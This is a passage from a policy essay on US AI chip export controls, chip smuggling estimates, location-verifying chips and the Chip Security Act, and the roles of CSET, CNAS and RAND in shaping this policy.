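Advanced chips in turn need advanced tools. A chip factory, or fab, uses light to print circuits on silicon. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, called the lithography machines that do this China's main chokepoint, meaning an input that the country needed and could buy from only a few foreign companies. The industry labels each generation of the process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for denser chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost more than $100 million each and which fabs need for chips at 5 nm and below. The previous type, argon fluoride immersion, comes only from ASML and Nikon of Japan. American and Japanese companies lead in most of the other advanced tools, such as those that deposit and etch layers of material.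 Six Dutch, American and Japanese companies held 78 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment.

Khan concluded that without these tools Chinese fabs would eventually be unable to make chips finer than 90 nm, whereas leading AI chips typically needed 16 nm or less. China would struggle to build its own machines because it lacked engineers with practical skills that can be learned only on the job. Khan thought China would very likely fail to create a competitive lithography industry within ten years. He also listed the drawbacks of controls. Toolmakers would lose sales and might move abroad, as American satellite makers had done under earlier controls, and China might retaliate.

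Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, turned this analysis into a plan that had to be carried out in order. The United States and its allies would first deny Chinese fabs the tools and materials for making advanced chips. China would then have to keep importing those chips, so its suppliers could control how they were used. The suppliers would refuse to sell to the army, supercomputing centres and human-rights violators, but sell to everyone else. A companion paper, Khan's *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, identified the stages of production where the United States and its allies had the most leverage.

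Khan wanted to spare civilian buyers because a broad ban on chips could do lasting damage to the American industry and would cut off revenue that kept it ahead. Private Chinese customers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state gave its own chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies. A ban on chipmaking tools would cost much less if the cut-off was well chosen. A cut-off at 45 nm would put at risk toolmakers' sales to a Chinese market worth $9.6 billion in 2021, compared with $1.1 billion for a cut-off at 16 nm. Even with the 16 nm cut-off, chips from the restricted fabs would cost about five times as much as the best ones for the same work.

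The plan was vulnerable to advances Chinese engineers could make with machines they already owned. In 2022 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produced 7 nm chips on older lithography tools by exposing each layer several times, which CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes as well beyond what experts had thought possible. Khan, however, had expected that a lack of extreme ultraviolet machines would hold China at 7 nm. That forecast has held so far. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, found in June 2026 that China still depended on foreign companies for advanced lithography.

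### What the Chinese military was buying

Withholding advanced chips slows an army only if the army uses them, directly or through civilian technology. Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies publish notices of many of their purchases, and CSET collected 66,207 of these from 30 March to 1 December 2020. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) took the 18,354 notices that announced an equipment contract and searched their titles for 14 terms such as "autonomous", "algorithm" and "unmanned". They found 523 contracts and removed 180 false matches, including some for military education, which shares a Chinese word with machine learning. The remaining 343 contracts were related to AI and made up 1.9 per cent of the equipment contracts.

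Of these, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and 63 were for intelligence and surveillance. Most of the suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. Only 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers appeared on American export-control or sanctions lists, which suggests that lists of forbidden buyers did not cover most of the trade.

Fedasiuk and colleagues also estimated that the Chinese military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military. This estimate is much less reliable than their contract count. They took the AI share of contracts, 1.9 per cent, and applied it to China's equipment budget of about $86 billion, as though it were a share of spending. The AI contracts that stated a price averaged $240,000, and at that average all 343 would total only about $82 million. The researchers called their estimate a floor because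 more AI money goes into research and development than into buying finished products, and because the most expensive projects are probably classified. But they also counted most equipment that a contract described as "intelligent", and could not tell how much of it used machine learning.

CSET's *Silicon Twist*, by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, appeared in June 2022 and used almost the same records to find out whose chips the Chinese military was buying. It identified 24 public contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi. It found no public order for a high-end AI chip from Huawei or any other Chinese designer. Zafar, in *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, reports that only 11 of the 24 contracts gave a number of units. The military had awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts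 in the same months, and CSET could not confirm that any of the chips had arrived.

Ninety-seven chips are too few to train a leading model; CSIS estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000. *Silicon Twist* is more useful as evidence about the law, because it found that probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export license from any government. None of the seven vendors was on an American control list, and one appeared to be an official Nvidia distributor. The Chinese military also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which could buy American chips themselves.

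CSET recommended controls based on a chip's technical features, regardless of the buyer, and wanted allies to adopt them too. It advised against an embargo on AI chips for China because it thought this would alienate partners in the region and endanger the American chip industry. It also admitted that there were too many unknowns to say confidently whether Washington should try to manage the Chinese military's access to these chips at all.

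Later studies draw on more records and support the finding about suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of 338 suppliers reported no state ownership. The research firm WireScreen examined 3,800 records from 2019 to 2025 and found about 500 cases of military units seeking Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which show what units wanted but not whether they received it.

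Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, uses these requests to argue for strict controls but concedes that some military applications, especially computer vision, do not necessarily need advanced chips. The better argument is that controls can affect the military indirectly. The military's documents repeatedly mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trains its models on American hardware. If the army adopts civilian models, slowing China's civilian AI also slows the army, but controls that exempt civilian buyers will not have this effect.

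### The rule and its thresholds

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It cited China's military modernisation, its work on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and its use of AI to monitor citizens in violation of their rights. The ethics camp shares the concern about surveillance. The bureau did not cite the safety camp's fear of losing control of AI.

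The bureau included civilian buyers in the controls because of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research. Earlier controls on Americans' activities generally applied only when a person knew that the work would help a forbidden user. The bureau argued that military-civil fusion made this hard to know.

The rule required a license for any chip above a performance threshold and for computers containing one. It also covered American tools and parts for fabs in China that could make advanced memory chips, or logic chips (which do calculations) at 16 or 14 nm or below. American citizens and companies needed a license to support such fabs even if they supplied no American goods. The government reviewed license applications case by case for fabs in China owned by American or allied companies, while most other applications faced a presumption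 of denial.

Most of the chips came from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, outside ordinary American jurisdiction. The bureau controlled them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to foreign-made items if certain American technology or software went into producing them. Khan had noted that no advanced fab could operate without American equipment. Very few manufacturers could therefore escape the rule.

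Kendler (2022) explained to companies in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that a chip needed a license only if it could both perform 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. When the links are slow, fast processors have to wait for data.

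Nvidia's A100 shows how the test worked. A chip can do more operations a second on shorter numbers, so the speed limit can also be written as 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, as in eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Multiplying trillions of operations by bits gives 4,800 in both cases. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992, about 4 per cent above the limit. Its link speed is exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The rule covered speeds of 600 "or more", according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, so the A100 needed a license.

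Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with slower links. Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China* lists it at the A100's calculating speed of 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second. But its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no license. Nvidia said customers could not reprogram the chip to exceed the limit, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

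The link-speed test turned out to be a mistake. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the H800, a similarly modified version of a newer Nvidia chip, and the model's performance startled investors, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. The US government had already dropped the test in October 2023 and relied on computing performance instead, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia stock falls after US government restricts export of H800, A800*.

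### How much came from CSET

The rule followed CSET's advice closely on tools and departed from it on chips.

| Matter | CSET's advice, 2019 to 2022 | The October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for advanced Chinese fabs | Presume denial | Presumed denial |
| Cut-off for logic fabs | Several options, including 16 nm | 16 or 14 nm |
| Fabs in China owned by allied companies | Exempt them under conditions | Reviewed them case by case |
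| Chips made in other countries | Prefer joint controls, and use the foreign direct product rule narrowly | Used the foreign direct product rule |
| Which chips to control | By buyer and use (2021), then by technical features (2022) | By technical features |
| Civilian buyers in China | Keep selling to them (2021) | Presumed denial above the threshold |
| Allies | Act together | Acted first and sought allied controls afterwards |

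Some of the similarities are weak evidence of influence because governments had acted before CSET published. The Dutch government decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's license to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and Khan's first paper appeared that December. The US government had already used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, and Khan cited that case as proof that the rule worked. Anyone who studied the supply chain would also have noticed ASML's monopoly. The 16 nm cut-off and the exception for allied companies' fabs are more specific matches, but officials could have arrived at both by consulting the industry.

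*Silicon Twist* recommended regulating chips by their features because officials could not reliably identify military buyers, and the rule took the same approach for the same reason. However, the paper came out only four months before the October rule, and Nvidia and AMD had received letters restricting their best chips several weeks before the rule. The paper may have strengthened a case that officials were already making.

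The documented influence came through people, above all Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought into the White House. In explaining the rule's purpose, Kendler cited a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, but no CSET paper. CSET is indirectly linked to the report, because Matheny had sat on the commission and it had drawn on CSET's research. But the passages Kendler quoted describe AI's value to armies and economies and do not discuss chips.

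This is good evidence that people from CSET helped shape the rule. The evidence that Khan's papers did so is circumstantial, and the differences between the papers and the rule suggest that Washington did not simply adopt his proposals. Khan wanted China to remain a customer because a supplier has leverage only over those who still buy from it. Kendler, however, said that the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage in advanced chips and would seek "as large of a lead as possible".

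Khan had also wanted allies to act together from the start. But the United States went first, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls on chipmaking tools in May and June 2023, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*.

### Does the policy feed an arms race?

Critics in both the safety and ethics camps say a policy of maximising America's lead encourages an arms race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in the safety camp, argues that racing leaves less time for safety. A developer that expects a rival to catch up in months has reason to skip tests that take months. Its haste then gives the rival reason to hurry too.

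Some analysts openly describe AI development as a race. CSIS describes the controls as half of a strategy to push China back and propel the United States towards AGI, and says strategic planners believe the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". Anyone who believes this will see little value in coming second and will think that a delay for safety could be disastrous.

Robert Wright, a journalist who writes on foreign policy, argues in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* (2026) that success could be dangerous too. If AI came close to giving the leading country total dominance, he writes, the country behind would have a growing incentive to strike first. China might attack Taiwan, which makes the advanced chips that American controls keep from China. As a precedent for restraint, Wright cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which President Nixon accepted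 limits on missile defence because a shield might have tempted either side to attack. The scenario requires Chinese leaders to be confident that dominance is close and that a war would prevent it, which makes it unlikely in any given year. But the controls remove one reason for China not to attack, which is that it would lose access to Taiwan's best chips.

The AI Now Institute, a research group in the ethics camp, argues that companies and officials use "beating China" to avoid regulation at home and to expand military AI, a criticism that does not depend on AGI or war. The export controls fit this argument poorly because they are themselves a regulation. In 2025, Washington restricted the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, and the company reported a $5.5 billion hit, according to ITIF (2025), a technology-policy institute that opposed the restriction. CSET's analysts also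 opposed a ban on state AI laws that year. A hard line on China is therefore compatible with regulation at home, though politicians can use the China argument without sharing CSET's other views.

The charge about military AI is stronger. Bresnick calls the controls a delaying tactic that "buys the Pentagon time", and wants American forces to use that time to harden themselves against Chinese AI and quickly adopt their own. On this view, China's military AI is the reason to restrict chips and also a reason for America to build more military AI.

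Defenders of the controls reply to the safety camp that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. Wright puts the American lead at seven months, which would let the United States hold back a dangerous model for up to that long without falling behind. With no lead, even a short pause would be risky. This argument is sound, though limited, and someone who fears loss of control could support chip controls because of it.

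The time gained by the controls helps only if someone decides to use it. The October 2022 rule did not require any American developer to test a model or delay its release. Most of the pressure on an American company may also come from other American companies, which the controls do not slow. Google, for example, created a fast track through its internal reviews in response to ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. A government that wants the largest possible lead will be reluctant to use any of it for caution, because each month of delay shortens the lead by a month.

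Buchanan's remarks suggest that the time gained by the chip controls might be used to build an American lead in AI. In the spring of 2026, he and Michael Sulmeyer, another member of CSET's founding team, discussed a new Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability on the podcast ChinaTalk. By Wright's account, neither mentioned an international agreement on AI cyberweapons, and Buchanan said, "Near and dear to my heart is building an American lead in AI." One conversation is thin evidence, and Buchanan has said elsewhere that he worked to make AI safe. Still, the case for buying time depends on having a plan for using it, and the controls did not include one.

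The other reply is that denying China chips slows the race by slowing China, which it probably does eventually. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. It thought China could still match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips, by concentrating the chips it had. That would become much harder if a single model needed millions of chips by 2030. But IAPS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* points out that as chips and algorithms improve, controls meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability must cover more and more hardware.

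ITIF counters that denying China chips also speeds up its drive for self-sufficiency, and according to an article in Lawfare, scarcity pushes Chinese companies closer to the government, whose help they need to get resources. Bresnick replies that Beijing decided more than ten years ago to end its dependence on foreign chips and will keep subsidising its industry whatever Washington does. This is convincing about the state but less so about private buyers. According to Khan's figures from 2021, they spent much more than the government did, and a company that can no longer buy from Nvidia has a new reason to buy from Huawei. The 2022 rule redirected only the spending on the most advanced chips, which matter most for AI.

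Even if the controls slow China, they may not slow progress at the frontier, because the leading developers are American and set the pace at which new abilities appear. The controls do not slow these companies and could help them, since scarce chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China may go to American data centres. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, counts it as a success that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap may grow to 17 times by 2027. With a lead that large, American companies might decide that they can wait, and Beijing might decide that it is running out of time, as Wright fears.

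The case that denying chips slows a race is stronger when the buyer can regain access by changing its behaviour. In 2021, Khan proposed a similar approach in which sellers would report who was buying AI chips and how many, and governments would restrict buyers found to be developing AI unsafely "in ways that could prompt a race to the bottom". A Chinese laboratory that took care could have kept its supply under that proposal. The 2022 rule gave laboratories no such incentive, because they faced a presumption of denial however careful they were.

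## CNAS: chip smuggling and chips that report their location

The October 2022 rule stops Nvidia from selling its best chips to a company in Shenzhen, but it does much less to stop a broker in Malaysia from buying them and shipping them on. Analysts at CNAS have worked on this gap since 2023. They have estimated how many chips get through it and proposed chips that can prove where they are. By December 2026, Congress was close to writing a version of that proposal into law.

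### Who works at CNAS and who pays for it

CNAS has close ties to defence officials of both parties. Robert Work ran it before he became deputy secretary of defense under President Obama, and Ely Ratner left it to join the Pentagon under President Biden. Richard Fontaine, who became chief executive in 2019, had advised the Republican senator John McCain. Elbridge Colby directed the centre's defence programme before he began leading Pentagon policy under President Trump in 2025.

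The centre's donors have included the defence contractors Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, the technology companies Google and Microsoft, and Taiwan's representative office in Washington. Grunewald and Fist (2025) acknowledge in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that Open Philanthropy paid for the work on smuggling. Erich Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which grew out of a research group in effective altruism and produced the paper jointly with CNAS. Tim Fist, an engineer who spent five years working on AI chips and software, is an adjunct fellow at CNAS.

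In February 2021 the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the federal government, accused CNAS of conflicts of interest. Its report, by Brett Heinz and Erica Jung, argued that CNAS had recommended policies that would benefit its donors without always disclosing the connection. One well-documented case also concerned an export control. According to leaked emails that The Intercept published in 2017, the United Arab Emirates agreed to pay CNAS $250,000 for a study of export limits on military drones, which the Emirates wanted to buy.

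CNAS answers such criticism with its published rules. It says it keeps sole editorial control of its work, does no lobbying, and names all its donors on its website every year. It also takes no institutional positions, so each publication represents only its authors' views. The annual list is a weak safeguard for someone reading a single report, because they would have to look up the donors and work out which ones stood to gain. The smuggling paper names its funder at the front, which is better. The commercial interest to check there is indirect, through Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which supports chip controls.

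Several CNAS analysts want chips that report their location, but this view can't be attributed to CNAS itself, which has a rule against taking institutional positions.

### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody counts smuggled chips, and the law gives sellers little reason to start. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so a company is safer knowing little about where its chips end up. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its enforcement budget in 2024 was $55 million. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made more than twice that in profit from three deals that journalists uncovered.

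In one of those deals, a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company with its own website and email address. The broker then rented space in a Malaysian data centre and put the chips there in case Nvidia sent inspectors. The chips went to China some weeks later.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives roughly 100,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake and the largest deals never appear online.

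Their main estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range and calculates the result, to show how much the results vary. They modelled two smuggling routes. In one, many small vendors buy chips through shell companies. In the other, real cloud companies in Southeast Asia order chips in bulk and divert a large part of them to China. The results for 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of about 140,000. In 2023, the same researchers had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort.

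For the route through small vendors, the model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Grunewald and Fist put the number of vendors between 38 and 150, because journalists had found about 70 and so had they in their own searches. They put average sales between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Middling values from these ranges, such as 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month, give 117,000 chips a year, close to their median.

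Sales per vendor are the weakest part of the estimate. The top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom, so this guess matters far more than the number of vendors. It is also odd that Grunewald and Fist used the reported average as their lowest plausible value. That average, from their own compilation of news reports, is about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month. If 75 vendors had each sold 200 chips, the total would have been 15,000, about a ninth of the median. They went higher because reporters had found single deals for 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and a few sellers that size would raise the average a great deal. But they concede that journalists are more likely to hear about big deals than small ones.

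There is less evidence for the bulk route. Grunewald and Fist gave it a 20 per cent chance of operating alongside the small vendors. They assumed between one and ten front companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. At the top of those ranges, this route alone would deliver almost a million chips, so it raises the upper end of the estimate. They also say they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably understated its difficulties. The evidence supports a figure of tens of thousands of chips in 2024 well, but the median of 140,000 is an informed guess that could easily be several times too high.

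At the median estimate, smuggled chips would account for about 10 per cent of the capacity for training models that China acquired that year, with a range from 1 to 40 per cent. Much of the rest came from Nvidia's legal sales, reportedly a million H20s in 2024, and from Huawei chips, many of them made in Taiwan.

### What has come out since

Later evidence has strengthened the case that smuggling is large, but its size is still uncertain. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. At the price in the Malaysian deal, about $50,000 a chip, that sum would buy 50,000 chips. If prosecutors prove the charges, a single network will have moved several times Grunewald and Fist's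 lowest estimate for a whole year.

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the chairman that Nvidia's chips were, regrettably, being smuggled inside computers (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had not acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. In his prepared statement, he said the company did not knowingly sell to anyone who diverted chips to China (CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

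Both of Huang's claims can be true, and together they fit Grunewald and Fist's account of a law that rewards sellers for not knowing about smuggling. The testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but it doesn't help determine whether the number of smuggled chips is closer to 15,000 or 140,000.

### A chip that can prove where it is

CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, in January 2024. The report proposes governing AI chips with a security module similar to those many devices already contain. An iPhone, for example, blocks unauthorised software because a protected part of its hardware checks for a valid cryptographic signature.

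The module would hold a secret key that never leaves the chip, which would let the chip prove its identity to an outsider. It could also check that the owner held a valid operating licence and that the chip was running genuine, up-to-date firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware. If the licence expired, the module could slow the chip down or stop it. A more ambitious module could confirm facts about a calculation, such as how much compute was used to train a model, without revealing the model or its data.

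To check a chip's location, a trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer over fibre after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 by a radio link at the full speed of light. A smuggler who delays the answer only makes the chip look farther away.

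Grunewald and Fist think chip designers could add this feature to existing chips through a firmware update and place landmarks in key locations outside China. Buyers would prove a chip's location within a month of shipment and periodically afterwards. If a large batch stopped responding, the designer would investigate and tell the government. If a smuggled chip never responds, its location stays unknown, but its serial number can be traced to the buyer.

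Data doesn't always take the most direct route through real networks, so an honest owner with a slow connection may fail the test unless there is a landmark nearby. The test is also hard to apply near the Chinese border. A data centre in Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so its chips would have to answer in about a millisecond. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in a decoy in Malaysia that answered for the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* accepts that designers would have to harden today's security features before anyone relied on them against an opponent who owns the chip and can take it apart.

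A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip, so it wouldn't catch the remote access that Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complained about at Huang's hearing. He said Chinese developers were reaching advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

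### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025. Grunewald and Fist's paper appeared a month later, so it cannot have prompted the bill, though CNAS had published the underlying idea more than a year earlier. The original bill was close to what the two researchers recommended. It would have required location checks on restricted chips within six months, and required exporters to report any chip if the checks stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern.

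The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill at length, though Rehman has no legal training. The bill gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Location checks by signal delay are one of about four kinds that would qualify, and "periodic on-site audits" are another. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. The Malaysian case supports this objection, because the smugglers there had rented a data centre to satisfy a visitor. If Commerce chose audits alone, the law would rely on the kind of inspection that Grunewald and Fist proposed to replace.

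The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in technical discussions with Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, Nvidia's own staff reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

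Nvidia has since largely confirmed Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified, it announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its tool Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it estimates location partly from communication delays. It already covered more than 100,000 chips in data centres, so it is hard to argue that the technology is infeasible. This doesn't show that it would withstand a determined smuggler, since the customers who have used it so far had no reason to cheat.

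The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 members moved to add three export-control measures to it, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version.

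Scott backed the chip measures for the first time on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the defence bill within days. None of this was law as of 4 December 2026, and the final wording will determine whether Commerce must require location checks or may settle for something weaker.

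### Security, privacy and foreign customers

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published the company's case against building controls into chips. He argued that a hidden way to disable a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile states will eventually find. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in key for law enforcement that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it and the project collapsed.

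The argument is strong against a remote off switch. An attacker who took control of one could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones, and the operating licences in *Secure, Governable Chips* are close to such a switch. The argument is much weaker against a location check, which gives an outsider no power over the chip. An attacker who broke the check could at most fake a chip's location or learn roughly where it is. New firmware can always introduce bugs, but Nvidia accepts that risk with every update, including the ones that support Fleet Intelligence.

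On privacy, Grunewald and Fist reply that a check by signal delay gives the chip's designer no access to the customer's data. They say it reveals only a rough location, and only when the owner chooses to take part. But they also want the government to make regular checks a condition of importing chips, and an owner who would lose the chips by refusing has little choice. Their claim that the check reveals little does hold up, because the location of a data centre that fills a building and draws as much power as a town is not secret anyway.

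Foreign buyers may still suspect that chips that report their location contain back doors. In July 2025, while Congress was considering the tracking bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. A company in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could share that suspicion and buy from Huawei instead, and the industry association fears that the bill will reduce its members' exports. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that reliable verification would increase exports by speeding up approvals and opening new markets. They make location technology and acknowledged that they would profit, so their forecast deserves less weight. Grunewald and Fist offer a better reason for exporters to cooperate. If smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore continues, Washington may extend the ban to those countries, and a buyer there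 would probably prefer a chip that reports its location to no chip.

### One device for two purposes

Chips that reliably report their location or use appeal to the national-security camp because they make export controls enforceable, and to the safety camp because they could do the same for a treaty. A cap on training like the one Barnett proposes depends on mutual inspection, but no state would want foreign inspectors reading its software. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, described one solution in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would rerun parts of it to check whether the fingerprints matched. A developer who had secretly trained a larger model could not produce a matching record.

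Enforcing export controls and verifying a treaty on AI training would use the same security module and secret key, which helps explain why a CNAS fellow and a researcher from IAPS could write a paper together without settling whether China or AI itself was the greater danger. Enforcing export controls requires knowing only where a chip is, but a treaty on training depends on what the chips are doing and how many of them are working together, which is much harder to verify. A treaty would also have to cover chips inside the United States, whereas the Chip Security Act covers only chips that go abroad.

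Trust is the larger obstacle, because a treaty works only if both sides believe what the device reports, whereas a seller can impose a location check on an unwilling customer. China has already accused Nvidia of hiding back doors, and is unlikely to accept a module designed by an American company and used by the American government to enforce an embargo. China would also be making more of its own chips, without the module. Using the device to enforce export controls on China could therefore make it unusable in a later agreement. The best reply is that hardware takes years to develop and no treaty is in sight, so export controls may be the only reason anyone will pay to develop it. Learning how to secure a key against smugglers would also solve part of the technical problem of verifying a treaty.

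### *Catalyzing Crisis*

CNAS also studies AI catastrophe directly. Its AI Safety and Stability Project works on preventing catastrophic AI failures, on how the Pentagon tests AI, on compute governance, and on how Chinese and Russian leaders make decisions about AI. *Catalyzing Crisis*, a primer that Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote for CNAS in June 2024, explains to national-security officials why such failures should concern them.

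Drexel and Withers distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones and concentrate on the catastrophic ones. They look at four sources of danger. AI may help people do new things, such as make a biological weapon. AI systems have technical faults that their makers do not know how to fix. Organisations may connect AI to complex systems, such as power grids or military command, where a small error can spread. And pressures such as commercial and international competition may encourage developers to cut corners.

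A safety researcher would recognise every item on this list, and the technical faults include the difficulty of making a system pursue the goal its designers intended. But the safety camp's central fear is a system that resists correction, and the argument of *Catalyzing Crisis* does not depend on one. The paper describes catastrophes that resemble disasters governments have faced before, in which a technology fails, someone misuses it, or an institution responds badly. An official who thinks AGI is decades away can therefore accept the whole argument.

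This makes the primer easier to act on, because governments already know how to test equipment, watch for warning signs and plan for emergencies. But it leaves out whether an AI system could resist correction, the question that divides the safety camp from nearly everyone else. Testing and emergency plans depend on people still being in charge after an accident. If a system can resist correction, governments can't count on that, and the remedy is to hold off building it. The four dangers Drexel and Withers list are good reasons to build AI more carefully, but none is by itself a reason to stop.

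## RAND, the 2023 grants and President Biden's order on AI

In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $26 million for work on AI and biosecurity, and RAND researchers helped the White House with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI. Journalists and members of Congress linked the funding to RAND's work on the order. Some critics charged that RAND had influenced the order, some that donors were steering RAND, and some that talk of catastrophe was pushing AI's present harms off the agenda. These charges need separate evidence, though people often treat them as one, and the evidence for RAND's influence on the order is much stronger than the evidence for the other two.

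### The gifts and what they paid for

Between 2023 and 2025, Open Philanthropy made at least six gifts to RAND, totaling $32 million, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", the heading it had used for CSET.

| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A training programme in technology policy and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same programme and fund, RAND's graduate school, and a new centre for research on China |
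| 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a separate $10 million went to biosecurity in May 2023. That brings the total to $42 million.

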